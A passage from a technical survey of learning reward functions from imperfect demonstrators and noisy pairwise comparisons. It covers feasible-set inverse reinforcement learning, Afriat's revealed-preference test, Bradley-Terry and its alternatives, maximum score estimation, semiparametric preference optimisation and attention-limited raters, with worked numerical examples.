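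The problem is misspecification. A low β describes somebody who chooses almost at random, whereas these people choose the wrong action every time. Setting their β to zero would discard their demonstrations, as the feasible-set approach does. Kim and colleagues give a similar example for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators, but it leaves out the most helpful comparison, between the best demonstrator and the middling ones.

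They also compared the methods in simulations. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some demonstrators knew the right use of certain portals and otherwise walked to the goal as if there were none. The researchers recorded 100 journeys of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. The table gives the average shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward; lower is better.

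| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The improvement with single-portal demonstrators is impressive, since no individual knew more than a twentieth of what there was to know about portals. But all of them were competent walkers, which puts them closer to the workers who were right about most tasks. The measure is also a weak test, because a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0. To avoid choosing one, Kim and colleagues picked the feasible reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse. (A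 later section discusses such choices.)

In their language-model test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then tested the learned scores directly by checking how often the model scored a perfect answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the rate was 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

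Part of this advantage probably comes from the baseline, which in this test was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. Preferring the demonstrators to that baseline amounts to telling the model that real tool names are better than the placeholder. The maximum-entropy method lacked this information and fitted the demonstrators' answers, including their placeholders. Neither experiment used human demonstrators.

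In both experiments the researchers set every ε to 0.1, regardless of how much the demonstrator knew. They concede that real bounds may be unavailable, and suggest starting with a generous ε and reducing it while checking performance on separate data and how badly the fitted reward violates the constraints. This could work for tuning an algorithm, but it doesn't establish that the true reward is still in the set unless the separate data include independent evidence about what people want. A manager who knows that the company's worst driver wastes at most a tenth of the fuel has such evidence, but few people could give a similar bound for writing essays or answering medical questions.

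### Grading rewards instead of excluding them

Lazzati and colleagues object to the sharp boundary of the feasible set. In their example, somebody who always chooses optimally eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another differs only in giving 0 for the muffin. Both are outside the feasible set because the muffin isn't the best choice under either, but the first is nearly right about the muffin and the second is badly wrong.

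One proposal is to score each reward by the demonstrator's shortfall under it. The scores here are 0.01 and 1, and a lower score means the reward is more compatible with the demonstrations. If the analyst knows that the true shortfall is between L and U, the score is instead the distance between the shortfall under each reward and that range. For example, if the person is known to fall short by at least 0.3, L is 0.3.

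The main reason for the change is that nobody could collect enough data for a problem with millions of states. Suppose there are S possible states, all with the same two actions. One action earns θ in every state, where θ is between −1 and 1, and the other always earns 0. If an optimal expert takes the θ action everywhere, θ could be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the other action in just one state, θ must be 0. An analyst who hasn't seen the expert in every state can't tell which case holds. Lazzati and colleagues prove that allowing the expert to be suboptimal doesn't remove the problem.

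The score removes this problem because one unusual choice in a rare state hardly affects the return. With a million equally likely states and θ = 1, the exception lowers the expert's return by only a millionth. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm explores the environment until it can estimate the best return for any reward. It then subtracts the demonstrator's average return from that estimate and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. When a limited number of features describes the environment and the rewards, the exploration required grows with the number of features, not the number of states.

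If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, accepting rewards that score up to 0.1 is the same as assuming a suboptimality bound of 0.1, so someone still has to choose the threshold. A constant reward still gets a perfect score, and dividing any reward by 100 also divides its score by 100. But the analyst can now test particular rewards reliably without describing an infinite set of them.

### What economists learned from shopping

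Economists faced a similar problem decades earlier. They wanted to know whether a shopper's purchases were consistent with maximising some utility function, the economist's version of a reward function, without assuming a formula for it. Afriat solved this in 1967. In the account by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the data are the prices pₖ on each occasion k and the basket of goods xₖ that the shopper bought. A utility function that always increases with more goods can explain the purchases exactly when there are numbers uₖ and λₖ > 0 such that

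uₛ − uₖ ≤ λₖ pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ), for every pair of occasions k and s.

Here uₖ is the utility of basket k, λₖ is the value of an extra pound on occasion k, and pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ) is how much more basket s would have cost that day. The shopper can't have preferred basket s if it was cheaper. These inequalities are linear, so a linear program can check them.

Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 on Monday, and somebody spends £10 on two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the same person spends £10 on four apples and two loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost £8. Afriat's inequalities therefore require Tuesday's basket to be worth less than Monday's by at least 2λ₁, and Monday's to be worth less than Tuesday's by at least 2λ₂. Both can't be true, so no increasing utility function fits these choices.

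A few slips like this would make a large record of purchases fail the test, so economists measure how close it comes to passing. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they treat a chosen basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a share e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, so the purchases are consistent if the shopper can waste up to 20 per cent of the budget. Like a suboptimality bound, the index limits the size of the mistakes without specifying their pattern.

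The theorem extends beyond shopping budgets, which are simpler than most demonstrations. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) set out a version, originally by Forges and Minelli, in which the limit on a person's choices needn't be a sum of prices. It could be a limit on time or effort, for example, as long as the analyst knows what it was.

Unlike ε, which is in units of the unknown reward, the economists' efficiency index is a share of money spent, so an observer can calculate it from the purchases. The economists also assume that more goods are always better. This rules out a constant utility function, so purchases can contradict the claim that a shopper is efficient.

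An analyst of demonstrations could get a similar check from an assumption comparable to "more is better". Suppose the analyst knows that action B earns at least 0.4 less than A, perhaps because B breaks something. A person who picks B 30 per cent of the time must then fall short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.12 on average. If the analyst had set ε = 0.1, no reward function would satisfy all the constraints, which would reveal that this ε was too small. The 0.12 is a minimum, just as Afriat's index gives the highest efficiency consistent with a shopper's choices, so the person could be doing much worse.

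## Comparisons when the pattern of errors is unknown

A rater who compares two outcomes can err only by picking the worse one. Behavioural models of comparisons differ in how often they allow this error and on which questions.

Many models of human comparisons are random-utility models, like McFadden's in the first section. They add unseen noise to each option's reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed noise gives a similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Nobody knows the true distribution, so it matters how much an analyst can learn without assuming one.

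### Five assumptions about errors

P(A, B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. A link function F increases with the difference in reward and satisfies F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so the model doesn't depend on which option is labelled A.

| Assumption | Exact statement | What unlimited answers reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | P(A, B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) | The size of every difference in reward |
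| Another known link function | P(A, B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), with F known | The size of every difference in reward |
| Unknown link function | The same, with F unknown | Which of two differences is larger |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If r(A) > r(B), then P(A, C) ≥ P(B, C) for every option C | The order of the options, including some pairs that nobody compared |
| Sign condition | If r(A) > r(B), then P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 | That the majority's choice is at least as good as the alternative |

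Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model are equally strict. Starting with the unknown link function, each assumption allows every pattern of answers that the ones above it allow. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out this hierarchy.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 84.1 per cent of the time, and B to C just as often. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add, so raters should prefer A to C 96.6 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution, predicts 97.7 per cent. These predictions are so close that an analyst who knew the first two frequencies exactly would need about 1,000 comparisons of A and C to tell the models apart.

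Careless raters depart further from both curves. If they click at random on 30 per cent of questions and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry, they could prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, B to C 75 per cent, and A to C 83 per cent. Given the first two frequencies, Bradley-Terry predicts 90 per cent for A over C, and Thurstone predicts 91. A link function that levels off at 85 per cent fits all three frequencies. An analyst who doesn't know this function can't tell how large the differences in reward are, but can infer that B's reward is halfway between those of A and C, because equal frequencies imply equal differences.

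Some sensible patterns fit no link function at all. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine four cars. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 six times out of eight, car 3 to car 4 five times out of eight, car 1 to car 3 seven times out of eight, and car 2 to car 4 every time. With a single link function, the first two frequencies imply

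r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4).

Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4). Buyers should therefore choose car 1 over car 3 at least as often as they choose car 2 over car 4, but they don't. This is because comfort sways buyers unless one car goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel, in which case they always choose that car. Car 2 goes 18 kilometres on a litre and car 4 goes 6, so buyers always choose car 2 over car 4.

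These answers still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues prove that for any set of four or more options, some patterns of this kind differ from every model with a single link function by at least a fixed average amount. In their simulations with such data, the error of a Thurstone fit never fell below a certain level, while that of a method that assumed no link function kept shrinking.

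Strong stochastic transitivity fails if raters prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent, but A to C only 60 per cent. Since A is better than B, it ought to beat C at least as often as B does. Raters might answer like this if A and C are so different that they are hard to compare. The sign condition still holds, because the better option wins a majority in each pair.

Without strong transitivity, comparisons support fewer conclusions. If A beats C 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent, strong transitivity implies that A is at least as good as B, even if nobody has compared them. The sign condition implies nothing about A and B. Counting wins also becomes unreliable. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that win counts recover the true order in a broad class of models, including those with strong transitivity. But if A beats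 both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time, B has the best average win rate, at 74 per cent, although A beats it more often than not.

This affects chatbot leaderboards. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that Bradley-Terry scores can be biased when the link function is wrong. They offer several alternatives that need no link function, including average win rates. Win rates are easy to interpret, but as the example shows, they need not rank options by reward.

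Strong transitivity also helps when data are scarce. Shah and colleagues show that, with one answer for each pair of n options, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities can fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, almost as fast as under Bradley-Terry. The worst-case error under the sign condition alone is almost as large as with no assumption. But the best method under strong transitivity has to search through every possible ordering, and the faster methods they studied converge more slowly in the worst case.

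### Maximum score

Charles Manski, whose work on missing data appeared in the first section, turned the sign condition into a method of estimation in 1975 and developed it further in 1985. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. Let x be the list of differences in features between options A and B, and θ the unknown weights. A rater prefers A when

θ · x + ε ≥ 0,

where ε is the noise on A minus the noise on B. Manski assumed that ε has a median of zero for every x. As *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) explains, this condition grew out of his random-utility framework. It implies that raters choose the better option at least half the time.

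The noise can otherwise depend on the question in any way, a freedom that *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes explicit. Raters may be careful about one question and careless about the next, as long as their errors don't favour one side. (The next section covers errors that do.)

Each majority for A over B implies θ · x ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights that satisfy several such inequalities form a cone, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes which option is better.

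For example, let the reward of an answer be x₁ + w·x₂, where x₁ measures accuracy, x₂ measures readability and w is unknown. Setting the weight on accuracy to 1 fixes the scale. If a majority prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), then w ≤ 1. If a majority also prefers (0, 2) to (1, 0), then 2w ≥ 1, so w ≥ 0.5.

This range settles some new choices but not others. An answer with features (3, 0) is worth 3, so it is better than one with features (0, 2), which is worth at most 2. But (2, 0) is worth 2 and (0, 3) is worth 3w, which could be between 1.5 and 3. The second is better only if w is above 2/3, so the choice between them stays undecided, and asking more people the same two questions wouldn't help.

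In general, the majorities settle a new comparison exactly when its feature differences are a sum of non-negative multiples of those in the old comparisons. For example, the difference between (3, 0) and (0, 2) is (3, −2), which equals 4 × (1, −1) + 1 × (−1, 2). No such sum gives (2, −3) or its reverse, so the majorities don't settle a comparison with that difference.

With a limited sample, the analyst can't be sure of every majority. Maximum score chooses the weights that correctly predict as many individual answers as possible, by maximising

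Σ yᵢ sign(θ · xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the rater chose A in comparison i and −1 if the rater chose B. In the example, every w strictly between 0.5 and 1 predicts the same answers and gets the same score. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) points out that Manski defined his estimate as the whole set of best-scoring weights.

### When the cone shrinks to a line

A feature that varies continuously can determine the direction of the weights. Suppose raters choose between (t, 0) and (0, 1) for many values of t. The majority switches to (t, 0) when t reaches w, so the switching point reveals w exactly. If t could only be a whole number, a switch between 0 and 1 would show only that w lies between them. According to *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023), discrete features generally leave a set of possible weights.

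The continuous feature must also vary widely enough. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the difference in merit between two competitors, a measured advantage for one of them, and noise. The difference in merit is 1 and the noise ranges from −1 to 1, but the advantage is always above 2 or below −2. The advantage therefore decides every contest, and the results would be the same if the difference in merit were 0.5.

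Maximum score doesn't always use everything Manski's assumption implies. If raters split exactly evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the noise varies continuously around zero, then w must be 1. But either prediction is right half the time, so this comparison adds the same amount to the score whatever w is. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) identifies such ties as a weakness of the method. They can occur when features are discrete but have probability zero when features are continuous.

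The method also converges slowly. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) reports that its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of answers. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many answers, compared with 100 times for most standard estimates. The score jumps whenever a predicted answer changes, which makes the best weights hard to compute. In 1992, Joel Horowitz proposed replacing the jumps with a smooth curve, which speeds up convergence if the choice probabilities are smooth.

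### What a shared link function adds

Suppose the majorities in the accuracy and readability example were 60 per cent for (1, 0) over (0, 1) and 70 per cent for (0, 2) over (1, 0). The sign condition ignores these percentages. But if the same unknown link function applies to both questions, the larger majority implies the larger difference in reward. Then 2 − 3w > 2w − 1, so w < 3/5 and (0, 3) is better than (2, 0). Bradley-Terry specifies the link function, which gives w ≈ 0.57.

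Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies this idea to training language models, where nobody has a short list of features. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set KL divergence of a reference model. For a prompt x and response y, that policy has the form

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ),

where π₀ is the reference model and τ is a constant that depends on how far the policy may stray. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

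r(x, y) = τ h(x, y) + c(x), with h(x, y) = log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels and the difference in reward is τt, where t = h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀). The probability of preferring y₁ is then F(τt). Since F is unknown, τ can become part of it. The prompt and both responses then affect the rater's answer only through t. Economists call this a single-index model.

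A developer can therefore search directly for the policy whose values of t best explain the answers, without fitting a separate reward function. A popular training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same rearrangement but assumes that F is logistic. Kallus proposes three learners that don't:

- Profiled: for each candidate policy, sort the comparisons by t and fit the non-decreasing curve that makes the answers most probable. Then choose the policy whose curve fits best.
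- Orthogonalised: estimate the curve by averaging the answers to comparisons with similar values of t. Small errors in this curve have little effect on the policy. The method can't distinguish a policy's t from its negative, so a final check makes sure that higher values go with preferring y₁.
- Ranking: fit no curve. Take one comparison that y₁ won and another that it lost, and look for a policy that gives a higher t to the one it won.

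All three approach the best policy as data accumulate, if the model being trained can represent that policy and some technical conditions hold. Kallus does not prove how quickly the profiled learner does this. For one class of flexible policies, his guarantees imply that halving the error could take about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalised learner and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking learner.

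The answers must also identify the policy. When the link function is unknown, stretching or squeezing the values of t does not affect the fit if their order stays the same. If each prompt had only two responses, a policy that treated gaps of 1 and 2 as gaps of 1 and 10 might fit equally well. Three responses constrain the policy further, because the gap from y₁ to y₃ must equal the gap from y₁ to y₂ plus the gap from y₂ to y₃. If raters compare all three pairs and the gaps cover a continuous range, only multiplying every gap by the same number preserves these sums. The limit on KL divergence then fixes that number, and so the policy.

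### Testing the learners on non-logistic raters

Kallus simulated raters with the link function

F(z) = ½σ(4(z − s)) + ½σ(4(z + s)).

At s = 0 this is logistic. At s = 1.5, raters choose the better option only 56 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but 94 per cent of the time when they differ by 2.

A Bradley-Terry fit to these raters can be badly wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the true reward is 2x₁ + x₂, so w = 0.5, and raters compare (1, 0) with (0, 1) and (0, 4) with (1, 0). The reward differences are 1 and 2, but the log-odds are 0.24 and 2.76, so the model treats the second difference as 11.5 times the first when it is only twice as large. The fit therefore gives w = 0.81 and ranks (0, 3) above (2, 0), although (2, 0) is worth 4 and (0, 3) only 3. An analyst who left the link function unknown would conclude that w is between 0.4 and 1, which does not settle which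 of these two options is better.

In the synthetic experiment, a small neural network learned to choose among 10 actions from 1,000 comparisons. Kallus repeated this 1,000 times for values of s from 0 to 1.5 and measured the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well with logistic raters. As s increased, DPO's reward fell, and the ranking learner's fell too because its practical version replaces a step function with a logistic curve. The profiled learner did less well overall but was hardly affected by s, and the orthogonalised learner did best throughout.

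In the language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, produced two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a larger model's scores served as the true rewards. The simulated raters again followed the blended link function. DPO did about as well as the other methods with logistic raters and fell behind as s grew. This time the ranking learner was the most stable of the new methods, and the other two were erratic. Kallus ran only four repetitions, with 64 prompts per evaluation, and advises reading the results qualitatively. Neither experiment used human raters, so neither measured how far real answers depart from a logistic curve.

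All three learners assume that one link function applies to every question. In the 60 and 70 per cent example, this assumption settled the choice in favour of (0, 3). But raters would give the same answers if w were 0.6 and they were about four times as sensitive to differences in the question with the 70 per cent majority. In that case (2, 0) would be better.

Raters could easily agree almost unanimously that a spelling mistake makes a response worse, but split 60 to 40 over which of two medical answers is safer. If the same link function is used for both questions, the inferred difference in reward will be larger for the spelling mistake than for the medical answers.

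The sign condition avoids this error by ignoring the size of majorities. But Kallus explains that if each question can have its own link function, any two reward functions that agree on the better response in every pair fit the data equally well. With flexible reward functions, two such functions can differ greatly and lead to different policies. He still sees value in maximum score for language models, since it would produce a policy that is best for some reward function that ranks every pair correctly.

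### Testing whether majorities form a ranking

Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The sign condition implies this, at least when no two options have the same reward and no vote is tied. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the only rewards consistent with the sign condition are those that make all three equally good. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) cites reports of intransitive patterns from psychology, beginning with Amos Tversky's work in 1969, and from competitive video games.

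The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Finding none is weak support for transitivity, because a small sample may be too noisy to reveal violations. Toyoda instead assumes that transitivity fails and tests whether the data rule this out. For every three options, the test scores how badly the closest intransitive pattern fits the answers. It confirms transitivity at the 5 per cent level if every score is above about 4.23.

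Suppose 100 raters compare each pair of A, B and C, and 60 per cent prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The closest intransitive pattern has an even split between A and C, and its score is 4.03. This is too low for the test to confirm transitivity, even though all three majorities fit the ranking A, B, C. With 110 answers per pair and the same percentages, the score is 4.43, which is high enough to confirm it.

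In simulations with up to 15 options, Toyoda's test wrongly confirmed transitivity in about 5 per cent of samples in the hardest case, which is the intended rate. An earlier test made this mistake more often as the sample grew, because its guarantee doesn't cover tied options. Toyoda's test requires the same number of answers for every pair, but datasets for training language models often have only one answer per pair and leave most pairs out.

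Strong transitivity has some experimental support. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 paper by Ballinger and Wilcox, who rejected every exact curve they tried but found their data usually consistent with strong transitivity. This favours assuming strong transitivity over Bradley-Terry, at least for the choices in that study.

Passing any of these tests shows that the raters' choices fit a ranking, but it can't show that they rank by reward. If most raters consistently preferred longer answers that were worse, their majorities would be transitive and the sign condition would still be false.

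### Rankings, risk and the size of differences

A complete and correct ranking doesn't determine which choice is best under risk. An earlier section showed this with returns of 0, 1 and 10 and returns of 0, 9 and 10, which give the same ranking. The same problem arises when a developer chooses between language models. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another writes the better limerick. Raters who compare answers to the same prompt can identify the better answer in each case, but their comparisons don't show which difference matters more.

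*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if the data record only which of two responses to a prompt is better, no algorithm can always select the model that people would most prefer from those available. Algorithms such as DPO still make trade-offs between prompts, but the paper describes these as arbitrary because the data contain no information about how people would make them. How often people disagree indicates the strength of their preferences only if a given majority reflects the same strength of preference on every prompt.

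Comparisons of lotteries give the relative sizes of reward differences without a link function. We can set the reward of the worst response to 0 and the best to 1, and call the reward of a response in between u. Raters choose between getting the middle response for certain and a gamble that gives the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of p, so under the sign condition, u ≥ p if a majority chooses the certain response and u ≤ p if a majority chooses the gamble. For example, if the majority chooses the certain response at p = 0.4 and the gamble at p = 0.6, then u lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

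The probability p serves the same purpose as the continuous feature in maximum score, with the advantage that the analyst controls it. Setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range for u in each new question halves that range, so seven questions narrow u to within 0.01. Repeating this for other responses, including those to different prompts, puts all their rewards on one scale, as long as every gamble uses the same best and worst responses.

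The drawback is that this adds a behavioural assumption, that most people judge gambles by expected reward. If raters treated a 10 per cent chance as a 20 per cent chance, they would switch at p = 0.1 for a response whose reward was 0.2, and the analyst would infer a reward of 0.1, half the true value.

Asking for numerical scores is simpler than offering gambles, but people's scores may not be consistent with their choices. Rastogi and colleagues converted people's ratings into comparisons and tested them against comparisons people had made directly, using a method that assumes almost nothing about the probabilities. The two sets had different distributions, so an analyst can't assume that ratings express the same preferences as direct comparisons and also show how strong they are.

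## Raters swayed by presentation or limited attention

Suppose 90 per cent of raters would prefer response A to response B if they answered carefully, but on every question they press the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. Such errors pull every percentage towards 50 but never past it, so each majority still favours the right option and larger majorities still correspond to larger differences in reward.

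Suppose raters press the wrong button 60 per cent of the time, but only on questions where the worse response is more fluent. If 90 per cent of raters prefer A on such a question, only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42 per cent choose it. Collecting more answers then makes the analyst more confident in the false conclusion that B is better.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that most methods for learning from noisy labels assume the error rate is uniform within each class, whereas errors in preference data typically depend on the question. Such errors don't always change the ranking. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), errors tied to an irrelevant feature didn't change the direction of the inferred preference when the features were normally distributed. But errors that depend on the question can do harm even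 when the majority of raters is right on every question.

### A default and an attention factor

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of preferring A to B as

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after careful thought. The attention factor β is zero or more and measures how much of that difference affects the answer. The default η covers everything that sways the rater regardless of the reward, such as the order of the responses or their format. Both β and η can differ from question to question. Bradley-Terry is the special case with no default and the same β everywhere.

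The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. In the standard version, β is 1 divided by the cost of information, and η reflects what the person would tend to choose before looking. Xing says the theory motivates the general formula but doesn't prove it.

Suppose 52.5 per cent of raters prefer A, so the log-odds are 0.1. The responses may be close, with a reward difference of 0.1 and an attention factor of 1. Or there may be a large difference that is hard to spot. Perhaps B recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, which makes it worse by 5, but checking the dose takes so long that the attention factor is only 0.02. Bradley-Terry treats both pairs as nearly tied. Xing argues that this is dangerous because raters are most likely to miss subtle faults.

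Low attention also makes answers much less informative. When the log-odds are 0.1 in either direction, identifying the better response with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 324 answers, according to Xing's lower bound. A single rater with an attention factor of 1 would be right about the dose 99.3 per cent of the time.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. For three options, this means

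ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

If the rewards exist, the log-odds around the cycle A, B, C sum to (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is zero. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, the analyst can set one option's reward to zero and find any other option's reward by adding up the log-odds along a path between them. Every path gives the same answer, because two paths with different totals would form a cycle with a non-zero sum.

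Attention that varies between pairs generally breaks this condition. In Xing's example, the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults. The log-odds are ε, ε and 5ε, where ε is small (here 0.1).

| Pair | True difference | Attention factor | Log-odds | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
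| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

All three majorities are right, but the cycle sums to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no Bradley-Terry reward fits. An analyst who fits one anyway gets, to a good approximation, the rewards whose differences are closest to the log-odds by least squares. Setting C's reward to 0 and writing a and b for the other two, the analyst minimises

(a − b − 0.1)² + (a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.5)².

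Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 0.2 and 2b − a = 0.4, so a = 0.27 and b = 0.33, and the fit ranks B above A. Raters easily notice that B is better than C, and this large majority raises B's score more than A's narrow wins raise A's score. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations exactly gives the same order, and so does setting ε = 0.4, which makes the majorities 60, 60 and 88 per cent.

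The result also depends on how often the analyst asks about each pair. With preferences and attention unchanged, the same least-squares calculation would put A first if raters saw B and C together less than a third as often as they saw each of the other pairs.

The sign condition from the previous section gives the right order here, because it uses only the direction of each majority. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, because B beats C more often than A beats C.

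Defaults can be harder to detect. If each answer's conciseness adds a fixed amount to its appeal to raters, the defaults cancel around every cycle, just as rewards do. Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly, but the fitted reward is the true reward scaled by the attention factor, plus a bonus for conciseness.

### Any reward fits with the right defaults

A better statistical method wouldn't solve this problem. Take any candidate reward v and any attention factors β, and set the default for each pair to

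η(A, B) = ℓ(A, B) − β(A, B) × (v(A) − v(B)).

Substituting this into the model gives log-odds of ℓ(A, B), so the candidate reproduces the data exactly. For instance, suppose an analyst reverses the true rewards in the table, giving 0 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C, and sets every attention factor to 1. Defaults of 1.1 towards A over B, 2.1 towards A over C and 1.5 towards B over C then reproduce all three percentages. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, and this is a version of their result for comparisons.

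If the analyst assumes all defaults are zero, the sign condition holds again, because an attention factor can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. The majorities then determine the order of the options but not the sizes of the differences. Any rewards with A above B above C fit the table, including 100, 1 and 0, because the attention factor for each pair can be its log-odds divided by the proposed difference. An exact tie could mean either equal rewards or no attention. The zero-default assumption can still conflict with the data, because no reward fits if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

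An analyst could also assume limits on the defaults and attention factors. Xing leaves such bounds to future work, but simple ones follow from the formula. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer A, so the log-odds are 1, and the analyst believes the default is at most 0.4 in either direction and attention is between 0.5 and 2. The true difference is then between 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 and 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8. A majority below 60 per cent wouldn't even show which response was better, because a default of 0.4 could produce it by itself.

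### Evidence from votes and eye movements

Xing looked for non-zero cycles in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that could be reproduced by giving each model a score and a part that circulated around cycles. The second part made up 4.2 per cent of the total.

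Some of that was sampling noise, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit. The cyclic part averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations and exceeded 3.5 per cent in only one in twenty, so the observed 4.2 per cent is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The misfit was also small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise, compared with 1 bit for an evenly split vote.

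Xing overstates this as a rejection of every scalar score, when the result rejects only scores combined with a logistic link function. The careless raters in the previous section, with majorities of 75, 75 and 83 per cent, have log-odds that sum to 0.61 around the cycle, even though they shared one reward and were equally careless throughout. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across prompts and people could also create cycles, so the finding is weak evidence for uneven attention.

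The other case study used an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was, from 0 to 3 steps. In Xing's fits, each step raised the log-odds of a correct choice by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the person. With a one-step difference, the least accurate person would be right 61 per cent of the time and the most accurate 94 per cent.

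Response times also gave information about how much better one bar was, which the choices barely did. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

Gaze predicted choices much as a default would. For a given true difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of true difference. The causation could run the other way, since people may look longer at the bar they are already inclined to choose.

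The bars are a useful test because the right answer is known, but their differences are all visible. A rater who overlooks a wrong dose may answer quickly and confidently, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish hidden differences from small ones.

### Showing each pair in both orders

The analyst controls some parts of the default, such as which response comes first. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give a way to use this control. They define an ancillary condition as a feature of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how an outside planner evaluates the options. Roughly, one option is better than another for a person if that person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the comparison open.

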